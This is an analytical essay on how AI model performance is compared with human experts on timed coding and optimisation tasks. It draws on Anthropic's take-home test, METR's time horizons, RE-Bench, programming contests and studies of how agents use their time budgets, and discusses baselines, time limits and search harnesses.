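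Anthropic itself makes the point about starting code in a footnote, warning that "the absolute multiple is not the figure to anchor on" and that nobody should read it as a speedup of real training. It recommends comparing models with one another and with the person who reaches 4× in four to eight hours. Used this way, the test solidly supports the claim that, on this task, recent models produce far faster code than an expert does in about a day, so they can be called better than the expert at work of that length.

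A measured curve of scores against hours would allow a stronger comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to work with. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. A ratio of the hours needed for equal scores has a clear meaning, unlike a ratio of scores. However, everyone in the pilot had AI help, so it provides no curve for people working alone.

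### METR's time horizon

METR also uses human hours to compare models across many tasks at once. Its measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is how long people take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

The researchers began with about 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks while being timed. The researchers used over 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They had no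 human times for 21 tasks, so they used their own estimates.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. Failed attempts don't count towards the length. On the two sets that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

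The models then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers chose a pass mark that represented human performance. For instance, seven research engineering tasks are each eight hours long, and their pass mark is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on them. These pass marks are also expert-hours thresholds, but they are based on the scores of people who actually worked for about that long.

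The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. Kwa and colleagues assume that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and β are those that best match the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent point. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*). A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, which is close to the real pattern, where the 80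 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

Averages hide a good deal of variation between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

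### Not a race against a person

In a head-to-head contest such as Anthropic's take-home test, a person and a model work on the same problem and the better score wins. METR uses people to measure how long each task takes and to set some of the pass marks, then checks whether the model passes. A model gets no extra credit for far exceeding the mark. If the training-speed test were part of METR's set, with 4× as the pass mark, speedups of 4.1× and 52× would both count as one success on a task of four to eight hours. This method avoids the problem with the multiple but ignores how good the best work is.

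The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself works. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but 16 hours is how long the tasks would take a person.

These scores also depend on whose time is measured. The people METR hires usually don't know the code they are working on. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

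### The latest values and the limit of the measure

In the original results, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) found the same long-run rate when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, although recent models have improved faster. Anthropic put the newer doubling time at roughly four months.

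The test set had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports time horizons of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it would fail half the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. When a model solves nearly everything, its horizon lies beyond most of the data, and small changes in the analysis can shift the estimate a lot. METR (2026) corrected an error in its fitting method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less.

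In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This result shows that the model can complete most of METR's tasks, but not whether its horizon is 20 hours or 100.

Below the ceiling, multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early rise in horizons may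 have required less improvement in the models than it appeared to.

METR published a major update in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but the human times for the much longer tasks are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a task so that a researcher can time them. METR's hours therefore depend more on the kind of judgement behind Anthropic's thresholds.

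## Who sets the human score

Anthropic's hiring record and METR's hours both depend on which people took the test. Many benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers about language-model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test.

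The human scores that do exist mostly come from job applicants, from experts whom researchers recruit, or from competitors in contests.

### Applicants, recruited experts and competitors

Job applicants have a strong reason to try hard, but leading specialists who are happy elsewhere may never apply.

Researchers who recruit experts can choose people with the right skills and control their working conditions. Recruiting each expert takes time and usually money, so the groups tend to be small. For example, *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had two people attempt each of seven tasks that required building an AI agent for a business. An expert paid the same fee for an adequate solution as for a brilliant one also has less reason than an applicant to keep going.

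Competitors play for money and reputation. *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the official page for a contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder, lists a first prize of one million yen, plus 600,000 yen if the winner also beat OpenAI's agent.

| | Job applicants | Recruited experts | Contest finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's take-home test | AppSci-Bench | AtCoder's yearly finals |
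| Who takes part | People who want the job | People the researchers can find and afford | The top scorers from a year of contests |
| What they stand to gain | A job | Often a fee | Prize money and a title |
| Familiarity with the task | New problem, often of a new kind | New problem in a familiar field | New problem in a format they have practised for years |
| AI tools | Allowed | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | Depends on the contest's rules |

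The right comparison group depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Such a sample makes sense for judging how close a system is to people in general, but it would be useless for the take-home, because most adults can't program an accelerator.

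### How high a record should be

When a company compares its model with the best person tested, the number of people matters, because the best score tends to rise as more people try. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve. About one person in a thousand then scores more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of a thousand people will usually be somewhere near that point. The exact expected value for *n* people is

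*E*<sub>*n*</sub> = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

Here *x* is a score in standard deviations above the mean, φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at that score, and Φ(*x*) is the share of people who score lower. The record is *x* when one person scores *x* and the other *n* − 1 score lower, and any of the *n* people could be that person.

| People tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that a new attempt beats it |
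|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,001 |

The last column applies to a new attempt from the same pool and holds even if scores don't follow a bell curve. A model that performed like a randomly chosen applicant would almost never beat a thousand applicants, so one that does is almost certainly better than a typical applicant.

A model that beats the best applicant's score may still be worse than that applicant. For example, a model might average two standard deviations above the applicants' mean, with scores that vary as much between attempts as the applicants' scores vary from person to person. It would beat a record of 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in about one attempt in nine, and anyone who saw only that attempt would think the model was better than every applicant.

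Choosing better people raises the record more than adding people does. Going from 100 to 1,000 applicants raises the expected best score by only 0.7 standard deviations. Ten specialists who average two standard deviations above the applicants, with the same spread, have an expected best score 3.5 standard deviations above the applicants' average, higher than the expected best of 1,000 applicants. But luck plays a bigger role in a small group, where the best of ten typically lands about 0.6 standard deviations from its expected value, compared with about 0.35 for the best of a thousand.

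Weak participants affect percentiles but not records. Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, studied Hash Code, a team contest that Google used to run. A team with 60 percent of the winning score would have been below the 30th percentile in 2018 but at the 90th in 2022. They point out that the contest had become much more popular by then and had attracted many low-scoring teams. Adding beginners would not have changed the winning score, so they shouldn't count towards *n*.

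### The pool behind Anthropic's record

Over 1,000 people have taken Anthropic's take-home test, but most of them probably took the four-hour version. Hume writes that about 1,000 people completed the test in its first year and a half, or roughly 55 a month. Anthropic introduced the two-hour version after May 2025, and Opus 4.5 had beaten it by November. Hume doesn't say how many people took that version. At a steady 55 a month, about 330 would have taken it in six months. The expected best score among 330 people is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 among 1,000. The smaller pool makes the record slightly easier to beat, but is still large enough to rule out a lucky result by a model of ordinary ability.

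AI assistance is a bigger complication, because the calculation assumes that everyone's score comes from the same distribution. Applicants could use AI, and someone who took the test in early 2024 had much weaker help than someone who took it in August 2025. The best scorer within two hours relied heavily on Claude 4, so the human record was partly a record for a person using an older model. The relevant *n* is the number of people who had a model that good and knew how to use it. Anthropic has not published that number.

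This help made the record harder to beat. Opus 4.5 would presumably have beaten the best unaided applicant by more, but there is no published score for such a person.

The scores give a rough idea of what the record holder contributed. Claude Opus 4 got the program down to 2,164 cycles after many hours in Anthropic's harness. The record holder, working with Claude 4 for two hours, reached about 1,790, which is 17 percent fewer. So in mid-2025, a skilled person added a lot to what the model could do. A few months later, Opus 4.5 matched the record holder's result with only a hint.

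### When the best in the world take part

Contests can attract much stronger people than a job advert. AtCoder selects twelve people in each of two divisions by their results over a year of contests, invites them to its finals in Tokyo, and pays for their flights and hotels. Because each twelve are the top of a much larger group, the winning score should be far higher than the best score among twelve random entrants.

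In the algorithm division, contestants look for exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. The heuristic division is more like the take-home. It has a single open-ended problem, and contestants keep improving their score until time runs out.

OpenAI sponsored the 2025 heuristic final and entered a model in it. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) sets a ten-hour limit and says that contestants are ranked by running their last program on new inputs, which stops anyone from winning by tuning a program to the inputs used for the provisional ranking. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model worked by itself for the full ten hours under the same rules as the people. It led for most of the contest and beat eleven of the twelve finalists. It lost to Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes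 as Psyho, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that he won by about 9.5 percent and described himself as "barely alive" by the end.

In 2026 the organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would suit humans. OpenAI's system won easily anyway, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was very hard to predict.

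The system also won the seven-hour algorithm final the next day. It solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. It scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A member of the OpenAI team said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6 and ran without internet access in a small harness that scaled up its test-time compute.

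The best of these finalists is close to the best person alive, at least in contest programming. The finalists had also practised the format for years, so they can't have lost because the task was unfamiliar. The 2026 finals are therefore much better evidence than the take-home that a model can beat the best people in the world at a timed optimisation problem.

Student contests also attract very strong competitors, but many of the best programmers are too old to enter. At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, though a one-problem lead in one contest is limited evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system got the same problem document and the same five hours as the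 students. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Google's model solved 10 problems, including one that no human team solved.

The result at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, was clearer. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a model specialised for the contest scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. The model had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. In 2025, five of the 330 students finished ahead of OpenAI's system.

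Entrants' skill varies more in open contests. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its agent came first in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, ahead of 804 people, using $1,300 of computation. That is a good result, but most of those people would never have qualified for the finals.

The human field in a contest can be weaker than it looks. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, ran a ten-day data science contest with 17 challenges. More than 400 people registered, but only 80, in 29 teams, successfully submitted anything. Three AI agents, with ten minutes per challenge, would have come ninth, tenth and eleventh. Each team's score on a challenge depended on its rank, and a team that skipped a challenge got zero for it. If every team had entered every challenge, the average overall score would have been about 0.52. The actual median was 0.156, so many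 teams must have skipped challenges. An agent that submits something for all 17 can therefore finish ahead of a team that did very well on only a few.

### Keeping a contest human

Contests face the same problem with AI assistance as the take-home. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) allowed people to use AI in heuristic contests but banned scripts that automatically generate large numbers of candidate programs. A year later this rule no longer worked. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat services had begun to write, test and improve code in a loop, even when the user had not asked for that.

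In August 2026 AtCoder banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests, with exceptions for uses such as code completion and translating the problem. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two reasons. It had become hard to ensure that contestants' own reasoning still affected the results, and people who paid for more expensive AI plans could gain a large advantage. For longer contests, AtCoder plans one division with AI and one without. The human-only division would provide a record that people set on their own, which the take-home lacks. AtCoder is also considering banning AI from its finals or limiting it much more tightly there.

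ISUCON, a Japanese contest, shows what can happen without such rules. Teams have eight hours to make a slow web service run as fast as possible, which is close to what a performance engineer does. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), who helped set the problem, says that the organisers put no limits on AI and included more components than in earlier years because they expected contestants to cope. According to *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026), the winner spent more than three months building and testing a harness for Claude Code, then let it run unattended for all eight hours. Because the winner's own work went into the preparation, using the winning score as a human baseline would mostly mean comparing a new model with an old one.

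### Standards for reporting a human baseline

Readers can't spot these problems unless developers describe how they got the human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but its questions about human baselines apply to any expert task. It asks developers to describe the participants and their conditions, and to justify how they summarise the human scores unless they use the mean or the same measure as for the model. For example, a developer who compares the best human score with a model's average should explain why. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

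*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against this standard. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but they reported many of them inconsistently and omitted a few from all three reports.

Here is how AppSci-Bench and the take-home compare on the main points.

| What a reader needs to know | AppSci-Bench | Anthropic's take-home |
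|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Two per task | Over 1,000 across all versions, but no figure for the two-hour version |
| Who they were | Applied scientists who had not written the tasks | Applicants for performance engineering jobs |
| Tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Any AI, and the record holder used Claude 4 |
| Time | About four hours, against a limit of three for the agent | Two hours for both |
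| Human scores reported | Both attempts and their average | The best score only |
| Model score used | Average of three successful attempts | One session with a hint, or the result of parallel attempts |

AppSci-Bench is the more open of the two, and its data show how much the result depends on which human score is used. Srivastava and colleagues compared the human attempts with an agent running on Opus 4.8. The better human attempt beat the agent on six of the seven tasks, and the average of the two attempts beat it on four. The weaker attempt beat it on only two and tied on one.

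Two people are too few to settle how the agent compares with humans. On the task of turning customer calls into structured records, one person scored 0.45, the other 0.74, and the agent 0.64. A third person drawn from the same population would have a one in three chance of outscoring both people.

The people in AppSci-Bench also had help from Opus 4.8, the model they were competing against, so the comparison shows what a scientist adds to the model. Averaged over the seven tasks, people with the model scored 0.58 and the agent alone scored 0.54. One difference was that people found out more about what the customer wanted. A simulated business user revealed details only when asked, and people uncovered 83 percent of the requirements, while Opus 4.8 uncovered 59 percent.

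The newer Claude Opus 5 uncovered 65 percent and scored much higher on the benchmark overall, at 55.7 percent against 39.9 percent for Opus 4.8 in the same harness. Those percentages are not comparable with the human scores, because they count the worst of three attempts on each test case. Srivastava and colleagues compared people only with Opus 4.8, so the small human lead may not hold against the best model they tested.

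## What a time limit does to the comparison

The scientists in AppSci-Bench had about four hours for each task, and the agent had three. Their scores show who was ahead under those limits, but not who would have been ahead after one hour or forty.

A person's or model's best score so far can be plotted against working time, and a test with a time limit measures one point on that curve. A person's curve starts flat because they have to understand the problem before they can improve anything. According to Hume, this takes about half of the two hours in Anthropic's take-home. A model reads the same material in minutes, so its curve rises almost at once. If the model's curve then levels off while the person keeps improving, which of them scores higher depends on when the test ends.

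In a hypothetical task scored in points, a person spends the first hour reading and then gains 10 points an hour. A model has 20 points after two hours and gains one point an hour after that.

| Time limit | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 | 20 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 22 |
| 8 hours | 70 | 26 |

After *t* hours the person has 10(*t* − 1) points and the model has 20 + (*t* − 2), so the person overtakes the model after about three hours and seven minutes. The model has twice the person's score at two hours and well under half of it at eight, although neither's ability at the task has changed.

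Halving a time limit also more than halves the time a person can spend on improvements. If reading takes an hour, a four-hour limit leaves three hours for improvements and a two-hour limit leaves one. Anthropic cut the limit from four hours to two in version 2 of the take-home, though the tidier starter code may also have shortened the reading.

### Contests where the lead changed

OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour 2025 AtCoder heuristic final before Przemysław Dębiak overtook it, so a shorter final could well have had a different winner. In 2026 nobody overtook OpenAI's system, and Dębiak told Understanding AI he guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to catch up. If he is right, the time the best people need to catch up grew from under ten hours to several days within a year. This comparison is rough because the two finals used different problems.

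Something similar happened with an older Claude model in a hacking contest that lasted several days. The researcher responsible for Claude started it 32 minutes late. After correcting for the delay, Anthropic found that Claude matched the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes but would have finished 22nd out of 161 teams. A 17-minute contest would therefore have made it look like one of the best hackers in the field. Claude was at least as fast as the elite teams on the challenges it could solve, so it presumably fell behind because of the ones it couldn't.

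An AI can win a short contest by finding a better algorithm as well as by reading fast. Sakana AI's agent won a four-hour AtCoder contest, where it found an algorithm that outperformed the one the problem's authors had in mind.

### RE-Bench and the eight-hour mark

METR's RE-Bench (2024) is a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) says it measures whether agents can automate a single day of such work. METR later included the tasks in its time-horizon research, with a pass mark based on about eight hours of human work.

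Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page collects METR's pass-or-fail results for 37 models.

| Model | Share of attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These models came out between September 2024 and February 2026. Progress was less steady than it looks in the table, since two later OpenAI models passed less often than GPT-5: GPT-5.2 passed 35 percent of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 25 percent. But Opus 4.6 almost always passed, so RE-Bench at this pass mark is now mostly of historical interest.

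Passing means that a model did about as well as an average expert does in a working day. It doesn't show how long the model took, because passing in 40 minutes counts the same as passing in eight hours. It also doesn't show whether the expert would be ahead after a week.

### The take-home without a limit

When Anthropic released the original take-home in January 2026, Hume wrote that people with enough time still had the advantage over models. The release let anyone test this claim. The public version starts from the slow program but uses the chip from version 2, so cycle counts from the two can be compared.

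Many applicants had already worked past the old four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. Some of the strongest submissions made without a time limit contained small compilers, programs that arrange the chip's instructions automatically. With a working compiler, each new idea takes much less work to try, but a compiler takes a while to write and improves nothing until it works, so it is a risky choice in a two-hour test.

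In *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, sambhavg (2026) reports that the first program from their compiler took 2,107 cycles. A series of improvements brought that down to 1,498. Using some idle arithmetic units then cut the count to 1,240, the largest single drop since the compiler first ran, and the final program took 1,218. If sambhavg had run out of time just before using those units, the submitted program would have taken 23 percent more cycles than the final one.

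The public solutions also show how to get past the memory limit that had stopped Opus 4.5 and most applicants. According to corsix, in *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, the program looks up values in the tree 512 times, and each lookup needs eight loads. At two loads per cycle, those 4,096 loads take at least 2,048 cycles. But the top levels of the tree contain only a few values, so a program can load them once and then select the right one without going back to memory. This can replace more than 280 of the lookups, and the remaining 232 or so need only about 928 cycles. Two weeks after the release, corsix assured readers that a total below 1,000 cycles was possible.

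Models left to work on the public version improved quickly and then stalled. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro used software that repeatedly asks a model to modify earlier programs. Gemini 3 Pro got down to 2,160 cycles in about 30 minutes and barely improved over the next two hours. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, Yi gave the problem to GPT-5.4 in a single session, and it reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours. The best applicant reached about 1,790 in the same time, despite starting with a program eight times faster than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 later reached 1,347 and then made no progress for about an hour. Yi handed the program to Opus 4.6, which soon got it down to 1,280 and then stalled too.

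These stalls don't establish the limits of the models. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four Opus 4.6 agents that shared their notes reached 1,103 cycles, compared with 1,350 for one agent. sambhavg's biggest gain came near the end, after progress had slowed.

The lowest model score on Paradigm's leaderboard is 999 cycles, from one four-hour run of Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 in three hours. GLM 5.2 is the only model listed with two different running times. It reached 1,990 cycles in a three-hour run and 1,404 in 48 hours of repeated attempts, so running 16 times as long cut its count by 29 percent. Its 48-hour score was still far worse than Fable 5's four-hour score.

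| Who did the work | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Dmytro) | About 30 minutes | 2,160 |
| GLM 5.2 (Paradigm) | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| GPT-5.4 (Yi) | About 2 hours | 1,523 |
| GLM 5.2 (Paradigm) | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Opus 4.8 (Paradigm) | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| sambhavg | Not stated | 1,218 |
| Four Opus 4.6 agents (Qu and colleagues) | Until progress stopped | 1,103 |
| Fable 5 (Paradigm) | 4 hours | 999 |

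The 999-cycle result looks like real progress in how the program does its arithmetic. sambhavg counted 16 operations for each of 256 items in each of 16 rounds, or 65,536 in all. The chip can do about 60 operations per cycle, so the arithmetic alone should take about 1,092 cycles. To finish in 999, Fable 5's program has to use fewer than 15 operations per item per round. Like the memory limit, sambhavg's figure applies to only one way of doing the computation.

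Still, 999 is the result of a single run, and Paradigm warns that repeating its model tests may give different results. The leaderboard runs each program on nine random inputs and counts the worst result, which guards against a lucky input, but the model could still have written an unusually good program on that attempt. Paradigm also doesn't say whether Fable 5 had internet access. Detailed explanations of good solutions had been online since February, so the model could have found them during the run or learned from them in training.

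It is even harder to say what people can do alone. Paradigm reports 667 players and 14,165 runs on the leaderboard, but the rules don't require players to say whether a model helped them. Battistela, in *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, reached 1,158 cycles, which ranked only 32nd at the time, with some help from language models in spotting algebraic shortcuts. Tejo, in *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, relied on AI throughout and reached 1,474. Working alone, Claude Code had got stuck at about 2,700, and Tejo had to supply several of the main ideas. sambhavg doesn't say in the write-up whether AI helped.

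The public scores don't show whether Fable 5 has overtaken the best human. Anthropic's best human score is still secret, and months before Fable 5 came out, corsix thought a count below 1,000 was possible. None of the three players who described their solutions says how many hours they worked, so nobody can plot their scores against time spent.

### Whether agents use the time they get

A time budget sets only the maximum time a model may work. Yi told GPT-5.4 not to stop until it got below 1,000 cycles, but it kept ending its turn, so Yi had to check on it and type "keep going". Opus 4.8 also tended to stop early on Anthropic's training-speed test.

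In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how well agents control their working time. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the built-in time limits and asked each agent to work for a set period. Each agent attempted every task three times, starting fresh with a different requested time on each attempt. The requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and the longest for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

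| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which a run missed the request | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in working time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest request | 62% | 63% | 64% |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as it estimated the task needed. It ran over the requested time on 79 percent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 percent of the longest. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on a subset of tasks, most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Astra remained, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

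Astra's good timekeeping is less impressive than it looks, because a run can end on time even if Astra stopped working earlier. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 of its on-time runs on tasks that required using a computer. Astra was still making progress near the end in 11 of them. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and had put itself to sleep until the time was up.

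The agents were also poor at predicting how long they would need. Each agent's median forecast before starting was 15 minutes. When no time was requested, Fable 5.1 took a median of 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 and were usually too long, whereas people tend to underestimate. Astra was therefore much better at keeping to a time someone else had set than at estimating how long a task would take.

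More time raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks. Many of the tasks have a right answer, and an agent that has found it can't improve any further, so long limits may still help on optimisation problems. On the five benchmarks with more open-ended work, Fable 5.1 responded much more strongly to requests to work longer, and asking for 16 times as long made it work about eight times as long. It still tended to leave time unused. On one old AtCoder problem, it stopped after 61 minutes when asked for 150. Stopping early can also lower the score. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked for an hour.

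AgentTime ran each agent only once per task and requested time, so individual results like that last one could be luck. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so it provides little evidence about work that lasts for days. But it does show that a score after "eight hours" may come from only two hours of work. Developers should report how long the model worked as well as how long it was allowed to.

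Extra time can even make a score worse. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten models four, ten and twenty minutes to build prediction programs for four data science contests, and took the median of five successful runs for each combination. In 17 of the 40 model-contest pairs, the score got worse at least once as the time limit increased. Some of this is noise, and the models also received different instructions with each time limit. But the contests score predictions on hidden data, so an agent can replace a good program with a worse one without noticing. In the take-home, the simulator shows the cycle count after every change, so anyone can go back to their best version.

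### When a limit is fair

The two-hour limit was fair for Anthropic's decision about its hiring test. Applicants had two hours, and if Claude could match the best of them in that time, the test could no longer pick out the best engineers. The limit is much harder to defend when the scores are used as evidence of engineering ability, because Hume chose it to suit applicants' schedules, and even four hours is shorter than most real tasks in the job.

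Some work has tight deadlines, so a model's speed is useful outside the test too. When a bug is blocking a launch, for example, a model that can diagnose it within minutes has an advantage.

A short test makes reading time matter more than it does in most jobs. An engineer who spends an hour understanding a program may then work on it for a year, whereas an applicant spends half the test reading. Familiarity can have a large effect, as METR found when its contractors were many times slower than the maintainers at fixing METR's software. A fairer test of skill could let people study the chip and the starting program beforehand, and time them only from when they begin to write code.

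Equal time limits can also be unfair on long tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours. Epoch thinks the same job would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. The engineer would fail under a 14-hour limit, but both would succeed under a 17-week limit, and a pass-or-fail test would record a tie. The model may have seen the original code in training, and the human time is an estimate, but the gap is wide enough that the result would still depend on the limit chosen.

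Plotting scores over the full range of times avoids having to choose a single time limit. The curve shows when the lead changes, whether the person or the model is still improving when the test ends, and how long each takes to reach the same score. Later models keeping their lead for longer before people catch up would be a more informative sign of progress than another record score at two hours.

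The human curve is difficult to measure because it takes so many hours of expert time. Twenty experts who each worked for two, eight and 40 hours on separate but similar tasks would need 1,000 hours in total. Giving each expert one 40-hour task and scoring their saved work along the way would take less time. But the early scores would probably be too low, because someone with 40 hours has good reason to spend the first two building a compiler.

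## Long machine search against a single human attempt

Even a full curve of scores against time would not show how many attempts went into each score. An applicant gets one try at the take-home and submits one program after two hours, while a harness can run many attempts in that time and submit only the fastest program.

### How a harness searches

In the simplest kind of search, the harness gives the model the best program so far and prompts it for a change. The harness then runs the new program, checks that the output is still correct and records the score. It keeps the new program if it is better than the old one and discards it otherwise. It repeats these steps until time or money runs out.

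Engineers and models in ordinary sessions also try things, time them and keep what works. The harness lets a model continue for longer and start afresh. GPT-5.4 needed a person to type "keep going" during its take-home session, but a harness can do that automatically for days. It can also restart with a copy of the model that remembers nothing of earlier attempts, whereas a person who has spent two hours on a problem can't forget that work and start again.

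Attempts can run in series, so that each builds on the last, or in parallel, which takes less time but gives the model fewer chances to learn from its results. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design AI experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) warn that the two are not interchangeable, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while more hardware only allows more experiments in each round. Many harnesses combine the two, including the one in which four Opus 4.6 agents shared notes while working on the take-home.

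### Evolutionary search

A search that keeps only its best program can get stuck when every small change makes that program worse. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, including weaker ones that may lead to better programs.

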